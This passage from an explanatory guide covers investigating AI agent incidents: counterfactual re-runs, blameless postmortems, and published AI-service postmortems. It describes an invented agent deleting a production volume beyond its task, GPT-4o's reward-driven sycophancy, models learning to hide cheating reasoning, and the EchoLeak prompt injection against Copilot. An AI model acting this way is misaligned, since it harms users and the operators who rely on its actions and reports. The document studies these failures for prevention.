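Suppose the team follows this procedure and gets the following result, which is invented, like the run itself. The first row shows the unchanged re-runs from step 4.

| Note | Deleted | Spared | Deletion rate | 95% interval |
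|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdated | 14 | 6 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| corrected | 1 | 19 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

The difference is 65 percentage points. With *n* runs of each version and deletion rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, its standard error is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ) = √( 0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.05 × 0.95/20 ) ≈ 0.113

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 43 to 87 points. That formula is rough for samples this small. Newcombe's method, which combines the intervals in the table, gives 36 to 81 points. If the note made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 25,000 such experiments. So the team can be confident that correcting the note makes deletion much less likely, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

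It is harder to tell whether the outdated note caused the deletion in the original run, because that run happened once and nobody can repeat it with the corrected note. The re-runs still allow an estimate. Out of 100 runs with the outdated note, about 70 would delete the volume. Only about 5 in 100 delete it with the corrected note, so at most 5 of those 70 would have deleted it either way. The other 65 or more, at least 93% of the 70, depended on which note the model read. Using the less favourable end of each interval (48% with the outdated note and 24% with the corrected one) lowers that figure to about half. It is fair to conclude that the note probably made the difference, provided the original run was typical of the re-runs. It may not have been if the model or the server's contents have changed since.

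The note was also not enough by itself to cause the loss, since disk-helper did not delete the volume in 6 of the 20 runs that had it. The result does not rule out other causes either. A permission check that blocked the deletion would have prevented the loss in all 20 runs with either note.

The corrected note both removes a false statement and adds a true warning, so the experiment doesn't show which change kept the agent from deleting the volume. A third set of runs could test this by replacing the sentence about data-02 with a neutral one of the same length. If the agent still deleted the volume in 13 of 20 runs, the list of volumes alone would be enough to mislead it, and fixing old notes would be a poor remedy unless someone also added warnings.

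### AgenTracer: correcting each step in turn

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to label failed runs on a large scale. The researchers gave a model a failed run, the error messages and the correct answer. Step by step from the start of the run, the model proposed a small correction, and the system simulated the rest of the run. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive error. The researchers also introduced errors into single steps of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. Together the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems.

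They then trained a small model on these labels to find the faulty step by reading a log. Without access to the correct answer, it found the labelled step in 20.7% of Who&When's Magentic-One failures and 37.3% of the short runs. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model of the time, scored 19.0% and 38.8%. The trained model was clearly better at naming the responsible agent, scoring about 64% on both sets against Claude's 50% and 51%. When failing systems received its explanations as feedback, their scores rose by 4.8 to 14.2%.

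AgenTracer's labels may sometimes blame the wrong step. In the published procedure, it simulates each correction once and stops at the first success, so a lucky second attempt can make an irrelevant correction look like the fix. Suppose an irrelevant correction is followed by success 10% of the time, and the real error is at the eleventh step. The chance that one of the ten earlier steps is blamed is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The correcting model also sees the right answer. It is told to repair only the local error, but it could still include a hint in an early correction, which could move the label to an earlier step. Repeating each simulation, with and without the correction, would show how common these mistakes are.

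### DoVer: editing a message and resuming

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests diagnoses directly. The system splits a failed run into trials, each made up of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each trial, a model guesses what went wrong and rewrites either the plan or one instruction from the main agent to a helper. The agents then resume three times from a checkpoint at the point of each edit.

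The researchers counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They counted it as partially validated if the agents followed the edit and got noticeably closer to success, and as refuted if the agents mostly followed the edit but made little progress. The rest were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the new instruction.

| Tasks | Edited trials | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
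|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The cases where the rerun refuted the diagnosis may be the most useful. In one, the diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. With an edit instructing it to open the file, the agent did so and the task still failed, because the agent had already opened that file in the original run. An investigator who only read the log might have accepted the diagnosis.

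An inconclusive result can show that the agent lacks a tool it needs. In one case, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After the researchers added a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

But three runs per edit are too few to rule out luck. Disk-helper spares data-02 in 30% of unchanged re-runs, so an edit with no effect would still appear to succeed in at least two runs out of three about 22% of the time. DoVer's main results compare it with two methods in which a model criticizes the finished run, and neither rescued any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. The results don't include unchanged re-runs from the same checkpoints, so some of DoVer's successes may be ordinary variation.

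A successful repair can also mislead investigators about the cause. An instruction never to delete a volume would save data-02 every time, no matter what caused the original deletion. To support a diagnosis, an edit should undo the suspected error and add as little else as possible.

### When the outcome became fixed

Resampling a step from the same model avoids the problem of helpful edits because it adds no information. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the steps before a chosen point unchanged, reruns the model from there many times, and measures how often the run still fails.

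This could settle the choice between turns 8 and 9. If redrawing turn 8 saved the volume in half of the runs and redrawing turn 9 almost never did, the outcome was almost certain once the model had written that data-02 was unused. Redrawing turn 5 might also save the volume, but only because it changes turn 8. Shah therefore picks the latest step where redrawing still changes the failure rate by more than chance would explain.

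So far Shah has validated the method only on small artificial models with known causes, where it found the right step. The method does not cover real tools with side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed this method, DoVer and several others that intervene in a run. They found no report of how closely any method's restored runs matched the originals.

### What a re-run can't recover

Providers retire hosted models. Once disk-helper's model is gone, re-running the agent with the successor shows whether the successor has the same weakness. That is useful to know before deploying it, but it is little evidence about the original run. A team that uses a hosted model should therefore do its re-runs in the first days after an incident, while a team that runs an open model can keep the weights and re-run the agent later.

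The outside world can also change between runs. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't keep a web page or a database row unchanged. In this case, data-02 no longer exists, so a live call to `list_volumes` wouldn't include it and the agent couldn't delete it again. The team has to give the agent the volume list from the record instead.

Irreversible actions have to be simulated, and a simulated tool may differ from the real one in ways that affect the result. If the simulated `list_volumes` left out the time of the last write, the agent would lose the one sign that production was using data-02, and the deletion rate might rise with both notes. If the simulated `delete_volume` always reported success while the real one sometimes asked for confirmation, the agent would lose a chance to recover in the re-runs. Running the real and simulated tools side by side on harmless inputs will catch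 some of these differences. Ma and colleagues found that message logs alone didn't hold enough state to resume a run, so they had to collect new failures. Adding checkpoints to two existing frameworks also took considerable engineering work.

Finally, changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same failure. Suppose the list of volumes had also carried an old label calling data-02 unused, and either the note or the label was enough to make the model delete the volume. Correcting only one of them would leave the deletion rate near 70%, so both would look harmless. The rate would fall only when the team corrected both, so they would need to test all four combinations, which takes 80 runs at 20 each. The opposite problem also occurs, as Ma and colleagues found when several different edits could each make the same failed task succeed. The re-runs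 then show several places where the team could have prevented the failure, but they can't identify any one of them as the cause.

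## Writing a blameless postmortem when an agent acted

The re-runs suggest that the outdated note made the deletion of data-02 much more likely. They don't show why the note was out of date, or why an agent that tidies a test server could delete a production volume. A team answers those questions in a postmortem and then decides what to change.

### The practice before agents

Most software companies follow the model for blameless postmortems in Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book on site reliability engineering. Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The practice came to software from medicine and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal.

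Google sets the triggers for a postmortem in advance, so that everyone knows when one is due. Common triggers are downtime that users notice, any data loss, an on-call engineer having to step in, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure. Anyone with a stake in the incident can also ask for a postmortem. Google considers a postmortem useless unless someone reviews it, so senior engineers check whether the team's draft preserves the key data, covers the full impact, goes deep enough into the causes and has a suitable action plan.

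*Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) includes an example postmortem for an invented Shakespeare search service that went down for 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The postmortem lists a combination of very high load and a resource leak under root causes. Because it attributes the outage to both conditions together, "contributing causes" is a better term than "root causes".

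Google's later workbook also has a chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, and its example is closer to the disk-space run because a program did the damage. Google's automation was retiring a rack of servers and had already erased their disks when a later step failed. When engineers ran the process again, the list of machines to erase came back empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that class worldwide. Users noticed little, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

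The workbook compares a bad postmortem of this outage with a good one. The bad one appeared four months later, named the engineers at fault and proposed to "make humans less error-prone". The good one appeared within a week. Each of its action items had an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a verifiable end state, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines disappears. When a similar incident happened three years later, Google found that those action items had greatly reduced its extent.

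John Allspaw made the classic argument for blameless postmortems in a 2012 essay for the online marketplace Etsy, which his own site republished (Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*). He wants engineers who contributed to an accident to explain what they did and when, what they saw happen, what they expected and what they assumed. Engineers who expect punishment leave those details out, so managers know less about how people really do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and another accident becomes more likely.

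### Error budgets and a single deletion

Many failures are too small to deserve a postmortem, and reliability engineers have a standard way to decide how many they will accept. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for how often a service must work over some period. Engineers often state it in "nines": as Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* explains, four nines of availability usually means that 99.99% of requests succeed. The error budget is the number of failures that the target permits. With a target success rate *s* and *N* runs, it is

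budget = (1 − *s*) × *N*

A target of 99.9% over 10,000 runs allows 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 failures. While some of this budget remains, a team can keep releasing changes. Once it runs out, the team is supposed to slow down and work on reliability.

Suppose disk-helper makes 10,000 runs in a month and four fail. Three time out and one deletes data-02, a production volume. The success rate is 99.96%, and the team has six failures to spare. This calculation gives the deletion the same weight as a timeout. It might not count the deletion as a failure at all, since the agent did free some disk space and every tool call returned success.

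Google faced this problem before it had agents in production. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) says that error budgets suited web services that stored little, but that Google's products can now cause losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and lost data. It describes these losses as having "error budgets of zero".

A team cannot confirm a budget of zero harmful deletions by counting runs. If *n* runs pass without one, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After ten thousand clean runs, the next ten thousand could therefore still include about three harmful deletions. Stronger assurance requires a control that blocks them.

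A team that runs agents can keep its SLO for ordinary failures and add review triggers that apply however much error budget is left. An irreversible action outside the task should trigger a review, and so should the use of a permission the team didn't know the agent had. A blocked attempt at either should get a shorter review. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks on agents, points out that teams can learn from near misses as well as from accidents.

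### Which reasons for blamelessness still apply

Fear of punishment can't make disk-helper withhold information, because it has no job to lose and its trace exists anyway. But the trace leaves out much of what happened. Somebody gave the agent its credentials, somebody wrote the request, and somebody moved production onto data-02 without knowing about the note. Only those people can explain what they were thinking, and they have the same reasons to stay silent as any engineer at Etsy, so Allspaw's argument applies fully to them.

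Training can silence a model a little as fear silences people. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized models for reasoning about cheating. When such pressure is strong, models can learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. An action item that trained disk-helper's model never to write "data-02 is unused, so I will delete it" might therefore remove the investigators' best lead without preventing the deletions.

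The assumption that everyone acted sensibly needs more revision. Allspaw argues that an action must have made sense to the person at the time, or they wouldn't have taken it. Investigators work from this assumption with engineers because nobody can look up exactly what an engineer knew, but with an agent they can test it against the stored inputs. The inputs support it at turn 3, when nothing contradicted the note, but not at turn 8, when the model's input already showed that morning's write to data-02.

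The re-runs also pose a problem for Allspaw's argument, because the agent sometimes deleted the volume and sometimes left it intact when given the same outdated note. "It made sense at the time" therefore explains very little, and the team learns more by asking how often the model makes this choice than why it did so once. Investigators should also search the inputs for hidden instructions, which a file or web page may contain, before they assume that the model had good intentions and was working on the team's request.

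Hindsight can mislead a team reviewing an agent's actions as easily as one reviewing a person's. The time of the last write stands out to someone who knows that production lost data, but it may have been one entry in a list of forty volumes. The team could show the same list and note to a few engineers who haven't heard about the incident and ask which volumes are safe to delete. If half of them also choose data-02, the list is misleading.

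A model's provider can retrain it, and the team can replace it, rewrite its instructions and test the result from the saved checkpoint. So the first half of Google's maxim, that you can't "fix" people but you can fix systems and processes, doesn't apply to models.

The second half still gives better advice in most cases. A rule that blocks deletion of a volume in use protects data-02 from disk-helper, future models and tired engineers. Changing a model can also have side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which some edits to a model made it worse at unrelated tests. An instruction to "be careful with volumes" resembles the plan to make humans less error-prone, but the team can measure its effect. If the agent requests no deletion in 300 re-runs with the new instruction, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. That is much better than 70%, but still too high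 for an agent that runs thousands of times a month.

### "The model made a mistake"

Allspaw borrows a distinction between first and second stories from the book *Behind Human Error*. In the first story, human error caused the accident and people should be more careful. In the second, the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organization, and the task is to find out why the action seemed right. The same book's chapter on accountability, O'Reilly's *Balancing Accountability and Learning*, describes accidents as the product of several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient".

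"The model made a mistake" could easily become the new first story, because it is often true and embarrasses nobody in the meeting, particularly if another company built the model, and because a better version is usually coming. A team that stopped at that explanation after the disk-space run would switch to the next model and leave the outdated note and the excessive permissions in place.

The best reply is that the team can test this claim, unlike one of "human error", by starting a second model from the same checkpoint. If the second model never deletes the volume in 20 runs, the choice of model contributed to the loss, and leaving that out on principle would make the postmortem less accurate. So a postmortem can name the model's mistake if it also explains what allowed the mistake to do harm and gives a measured rate for it, without which the worry still applies.

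Other critics think that blamelessness already goes too far. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that software incidents are much less severe and far more frequent than those in aviation or medicine, so reviewing them is a normal part of holding people to account. It also argues that people can miss the chance to learn if nobody ever says whose fault something was, and that a culture that is too blameless is as bad as one that is too blameful. Agents make the objection stronger because a model can't be held accountable, so if the postmortem also excuses everyone who set it up, nobody is.

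A postmortem should separate blame from accountability, as the psychologist James Reason advised in a principle quoted in Aerossurance's *James Reason’s 12 Principles of Error Management*. Allspaw still held Etsy's engineers accountable, expecting them to help design the repairs because they knew most about their own errors. A postmortem can state which role approved disk-helper's permissions and who must correct them and by when, without calling anybody careless.

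A blameless postmortem deals with honest mistakes, which are most of them. If someone ignores the same action item three times, a manager should handle that outside the postmortem. An internal review also doesn't make a company answerable to the people it harmed. That accountability has to come from external reporting requirements because, as Ezell and colleagues observe, developers have poor incentives to share their findings.

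### Sorting causes into three groups

Ezell and colleagues' framework lists places to look beyond the model's last decision. It draws on methods such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an unsafe act up to the organization behind it. Their version for agents has three groups of causes, which the right-hand column applies to the disk-space run.

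| Group | What it covers | Candidates in the disk-space run |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding (the code around the model) | the standing instructions had no rule about deleting volumes |
| Contextual factors | task definition, tools, information | the request set no limits; the agent had more access than it needed; the note was out of date |
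| Cognitive errors | observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | the model overlooked or misjudged the last write; it didn't check before deleting |

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. The word "cognitive" refers only to flaws that an observer can see in the agent's output or behaviour, and doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

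The finer divisions are useful when they lead to different repairs. If the model overlooked the last write, a clear "in use" label in the list might be enough. If it noticed the time but took the write for a routine backup, the list should also show which program made it. The evidence may not show which mistake the model made. In EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, a malicious email could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognized them and complied anyway.

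They therefore recommend what an incident report should contain and what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it:

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | redacted logs, tool outputs without private data | complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymized identifiers |
| System | exact version, temperature, random seed, links to public documentation | change logs, training and evaluation records, secure access to the same version |
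| Tools | name, version, possible actions, access requirements | attempted actions, returned data, how the agent gained access, the tool's state before, during and after |

The developer should keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if necessary for an investigation. For agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, the period should be longer from the start. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, so it may be impossible to investigate their incidents fully.

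For disk-helper, the most valuable entries may be how the agent gained access and the state of the storage system beforehand, because its trace contains neither. When an attacker may be involved, Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, would also record reads and writes to the agent's memory, the tasks it delegated to others, and the messages between agents. They warn that an attacker can plant false memories gradually, so the six months of logs required by EU law may expire before anyone recognizes the attack.

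Unlike the aviation system, the framework has no separate levels for supervision and the organization. Its three groups cover only the agent and its surroundings, so a team could file "too much access" under tools and never ask who reviews permissions, or why nobody had reviewed them.

### When no component failed

Google has adopted a method that begins with that kind of question. In October 2026 it published the second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people who searched Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. The engineers wrote a thorough, clear postmortem. Beyer and colleagues use the case to introduce safety engineering, which aims to anticipate such outages as well as explain them.

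The underlying theory is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of component failures. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and chooses each action using its own model of the process. If that model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even while working as designed. A controller can act unsafely by failing to take a needed action, taking the wrong one, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing an action for too long or stopping it too soon.

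Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with a 2021 outage. A Google program, the rightsizer, reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. For one critical service, it received a usage figure that was far too low, and from that figure it correctly calculated a quota that was far too small. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone that the change was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

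During those weeks the system was in a hazard state, a condition that will lead to a loss if circumstances turn bad enough. A hazard state may last much longer than the accident, which gives engineers time to find it. In the disk-space run, the hazard began the day production started using data-02, because from then on the note was wrong and disk-helper could already act on it.

The rest of the run fits the theory well. The agent was a controller, and its feedback was the note and the list of volumes. The storage system carried out a valid request. The model's reading at turn 8 was a fault, but even a perfect reader would have had to choose between two contradictory sources. The analysis also includes a second loop, in which the team controls the agent through instructions and permissions. That loop had almost no feedback, since nothing showed the team which volumes the agent could delete.

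Google uses two methods based on STAMP. It describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a way to find hazards in advance, and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) as a way to analyze an incident afterwards. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares CAST with an ordinary root-cause analysis of the same incident. Google Maps had imported US Census data in which some city names carried an extra label, such as "Indianapolis city (balance)" for Indianapolis. Specialists had evaluated the data before publication but missed the wrong city names in six states.

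The original analysis found that the evaluation tool couldn't detect wrong city names and that the import policy didn't specify which states to sample. Its action items added checks for odd characters and a review of prominent cities. The CAST analysis examined why the import team had thought its policy was good enough. Earlier data sets had been uniform across the country, and the team had never imported city names from the Census before. According to an earlier version of Barroso's talk, the team had also received only cursory feedback when past imports broke the policy, and the controls had weakened as the data sets grew.

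The CAST findings go deeper, and they would help with imports that have nothing to do with city names. But Barroso advocates the method and compares the two on a single incident, where the second analysis could build on the first. Barroso says Google had used CAST on major incidents for three years by then, but Google has published no comparison of how often incidents recur after each kind of review. For STPA, Falzone and Treynor Sloss report hundreds of hazardous scenarios found, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks. A full CAST analysis of every agent mishap would be excessive, but drawing the control loops takes an afternoon and is likely to be worth doing after an irreversible loss.

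### A postmortem for the disk-space run

The following postmortem assumes that the team kept the payloads and did the 40 re-runs. The run is invented, and so are the postmortem's times, interviews and recovery details.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | While freeing space on a test server, disk-helper deleted data-02, a volume that production was using. |
| Reason for review | Data loss of any kind |
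| Impact | Production lost 12 hours of writes and had no access to the volume for 5 hours 8 minutes. |
| Detection | A production report failed. No alert fired at the time of the deletion. |
| Recovery | Engineers restored a backup from 02:00. |
| Luck | The backup was recent. Other volumes have only weekly backups. |

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days earlier | Production starts using data-02, which the note still lists as unused | storage log, note's edit history |
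| 14:01:50 | disk-helper reads the note | turn 3 |
| 14:02:15 | The list of volumes shows a write to data-02 that morning | turn 7 |
| 14:02:22 | The model writes that data-02 is unused and that it will delete it | turn 8 |
| 14:02:31 | The storage system deletes data-02 | turn 9, storage log |
| 15:02:31 | The one-hour period for undoing the deletion ends | storage log |
| 16:40 | A production report fails | alert |
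| 19:10 | Engineers finish restoring the volume | backup log |

Contributing causes:

- The note was wrong. The agent requested the deletion in 14 of 20 re-runs with the outdated note and in 1 of 20 with a corrected one.
- The model treated the volume as unused despite that morning's write. The stored input and reply show this, but the team hasn't tested whether a clearer list would prevent it.
- disk-helper's account could delete production volumes. The engineer who set it up had copied the permissions of an older agent, because no template for test servers existed (interview).
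- The production team didn't know that the note existed, so it had no reason to correct it (interview).
- The storage system deleted a volume in active use without asking anyone for approval.
- The storage system kept deleted volumes for only an hour, which made the loss more severe.

At turn 5 the agent also deleted logs it should have compressed. This didn't contribute to the loss of data-02, so the team tracks it separately.

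| Action | Owner | Priority | Done when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit disk-helper's account to test volumes | agent team lead | 0 | a deletion request for a production volume fails |
| Require a person's approval to delete any volume with a write in the past 30 days | storage lead | 1 | an automated test confirms the block |
| Keep deleted volumes for seven days | storage lead | 1 | engineers restore a test volume on day six |
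| Replace the note with a list generated from the storage system's records | production lead | 1 | the list changes within an hour of a volume coming into use |
| Create a permissions template for test-server agents | agent team lead | 2 | every existing agent uses it or has a written exception |
| Tell the agent to check the last write before any deletion | agent team lead | 3 | 300 re-runs with the old note contain no request to delete data-02 |

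The instruction to the agent comes last because the approval rule would protect the volume even if the agent ignored the instruction. The instruction is still useful because an agent that often asks to delete live volumes would tire the people who approve requests. The investigation found two of the six causes only through interviews, and would have missed both if nobody had been willing to talk, even with a perfect trace.

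### Drafting with AI

Much of the work of writing a postmortem is clerical, and Google has begun to automate it. Evidence of what the responders did is spread across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system that combines these into one timeline of events, actions, tools and the hypotheses the responders considered. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system also suggests which actions fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. Google uses the results to evaluate its own agents and improve its instructions for responders.

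*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a command in Gemini CLI, Google's AI tool for the terminal, that gathers the conversation, metrics and logs of an incident. The command fills in a timeline, writes a draft in Google's postmortem template and suggests action items. It can then file those items as bugs, assign them to engineers and export the postmortem.

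Despite its title, the article describes what it calls "a real (simulated) outage", so it demonstrates the workflow but doesn't show how good the drafts are after a real outage. It also puts the alarm at 11 a.m. at the start and at 3 a.m. in the conclusion. The second time may be only a figure of speech, but a reviewer should catch this kind of discrepancy in a generated timeline. Google has published figures for how much AI assistance speeds up incident response, but none for errors in drafted postmortems.

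After an incident involving an agent, it is safest to have software collect the times, identifiers and links, and people write the causes. A model drafting the postmortem has only what somebody typed or logged to work from. It would probably have found the write to data-02 in the list from turn 7, but not the copied permissions. If it comes from the same family as the agent's model, it may also misread the list in the same way the agent did. Google already requires the agent that writes code to be separate from the agent that tests or reviews it, and the same rule would make sense here.

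Carlesso and Medrano Llamas also propose to feed finished postmortems back into Gemini, so that each investigation improves the next. A wrong postmortem would then do more harm, because if a draft blamed the model alone and nobody corrected it, later drafts could cite it as precedent. With automatic assignment, an engineer may also first hear of an action item from the bug tracker, which is a smaller drawback. Google's workbook advises that everyone involved in an incident help write the postmortem, and their conversations while writing it are where someone is most likely to mention where the permissions came from.

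## What published postmortems of AI services show

The disk-space postmortem is invented, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published real ones since 2025. Most concern a model or product that got worse for many people at once, rather than a single agent that did harm. Three incidents are documented with enough dates and causes to compare: server faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in summer 2025, a spring 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and changes that weakened Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026.

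### Three faults at once

Three unrelated bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The dates below come from Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), and from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| a routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
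| a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| a compiler bug disturbed the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5, from 26 August for ten days to two weeks |

The routing error got worse from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. This figure doesn't show what share of agent runs were affected, because one run makes many requests. If each of disk-helper's 12 model calls had an independent 16% chance of reaching a wrong server, 88% of runs would have at least one misrouted call (1 − 0.84¹²). If the router kept each run on one server, only 16% of runs would be affected, but every call in those runs would go to a wrong server.

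Users were the first to notice the faults, which Anthropic's internal checks had missed. By late August developers were sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On 9 September Anthropic listed two bugs in the incident record and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. It announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes, and published its postmortem on 17 September.

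The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, according to a passage that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, suppose 16% reach a faulty server and the fault spoils one in ten of those answers. The score would drop by 1.6 percentage points. If the model normally scores 80%, the test's standard error is 1.3 points, so the drop would look like noise.

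Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers had trouble examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

The three causes were technical, but Anthropic failed to catch them partly because of how it tested. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ quotes, objected that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs, and that Anthropic planned more evaluations when it lacked unit tests. The objection seems right for the compiler bug, because a unit test could compare the selected tokens with a slower, exact calculation, and the model's ability to recover from mistakes wouldn't affect the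 result, although such a test wouldn't have caught the routing error.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, ran without malfunctioning but made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

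OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published the postmortem on 2 May.

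OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI describes no experiment that tested it. The postmortem names three candidate improvements (user feedback, memory and fresher data), so testing every combination would require training eight versions of the model.

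| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| offline evaluations, on fixed sets of questions | generally good |
| trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like the model |
| hands-on testing by experts | some thought the behaviour felt slightly off |
| evaluation of sycophancy | none in the release process |

The first two results outweighed the third. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had become better at getting thumbs-ups would do well in the trial whether or not it had become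 more useful.

So the training caused the behaviour, and gaps in OpenAI's release process let the model launch. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of that process. It also had no measure of sycophancy, so it could not quantify how much worse the model had become, and the postmortem gives no figure. OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to add sycophancy evaluations, to sometimes run an early trial with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates.

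### Counting goblins

A year later OpenAI had much better evidence when it investigated a less serious habit. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, when the company found ChatGPT using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out. The company wasn't alarmed until the habit grew with GPT-5.4.

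The first strong clue came from production traffic. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with those words.

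That didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy setting. The training records showed mentions rising in nearly the same proportion with and without it, which suggests that the habit had spread. Some of the model's own outputs had also gone back into later training data. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction against mentioning goblins.

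This causal account is stronger than the one for sycophancy, mainly because software can count how often a word appears. Detecting flattery requires a judge, which someone has to think to build before the launch.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's postmortem *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model. People who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

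| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | users found the agent less intelligent |
| old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Based on these dates, only the first two changes overlapped, and the third began six days after the second ended. The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) nevertheless describes the changes as overlapping.

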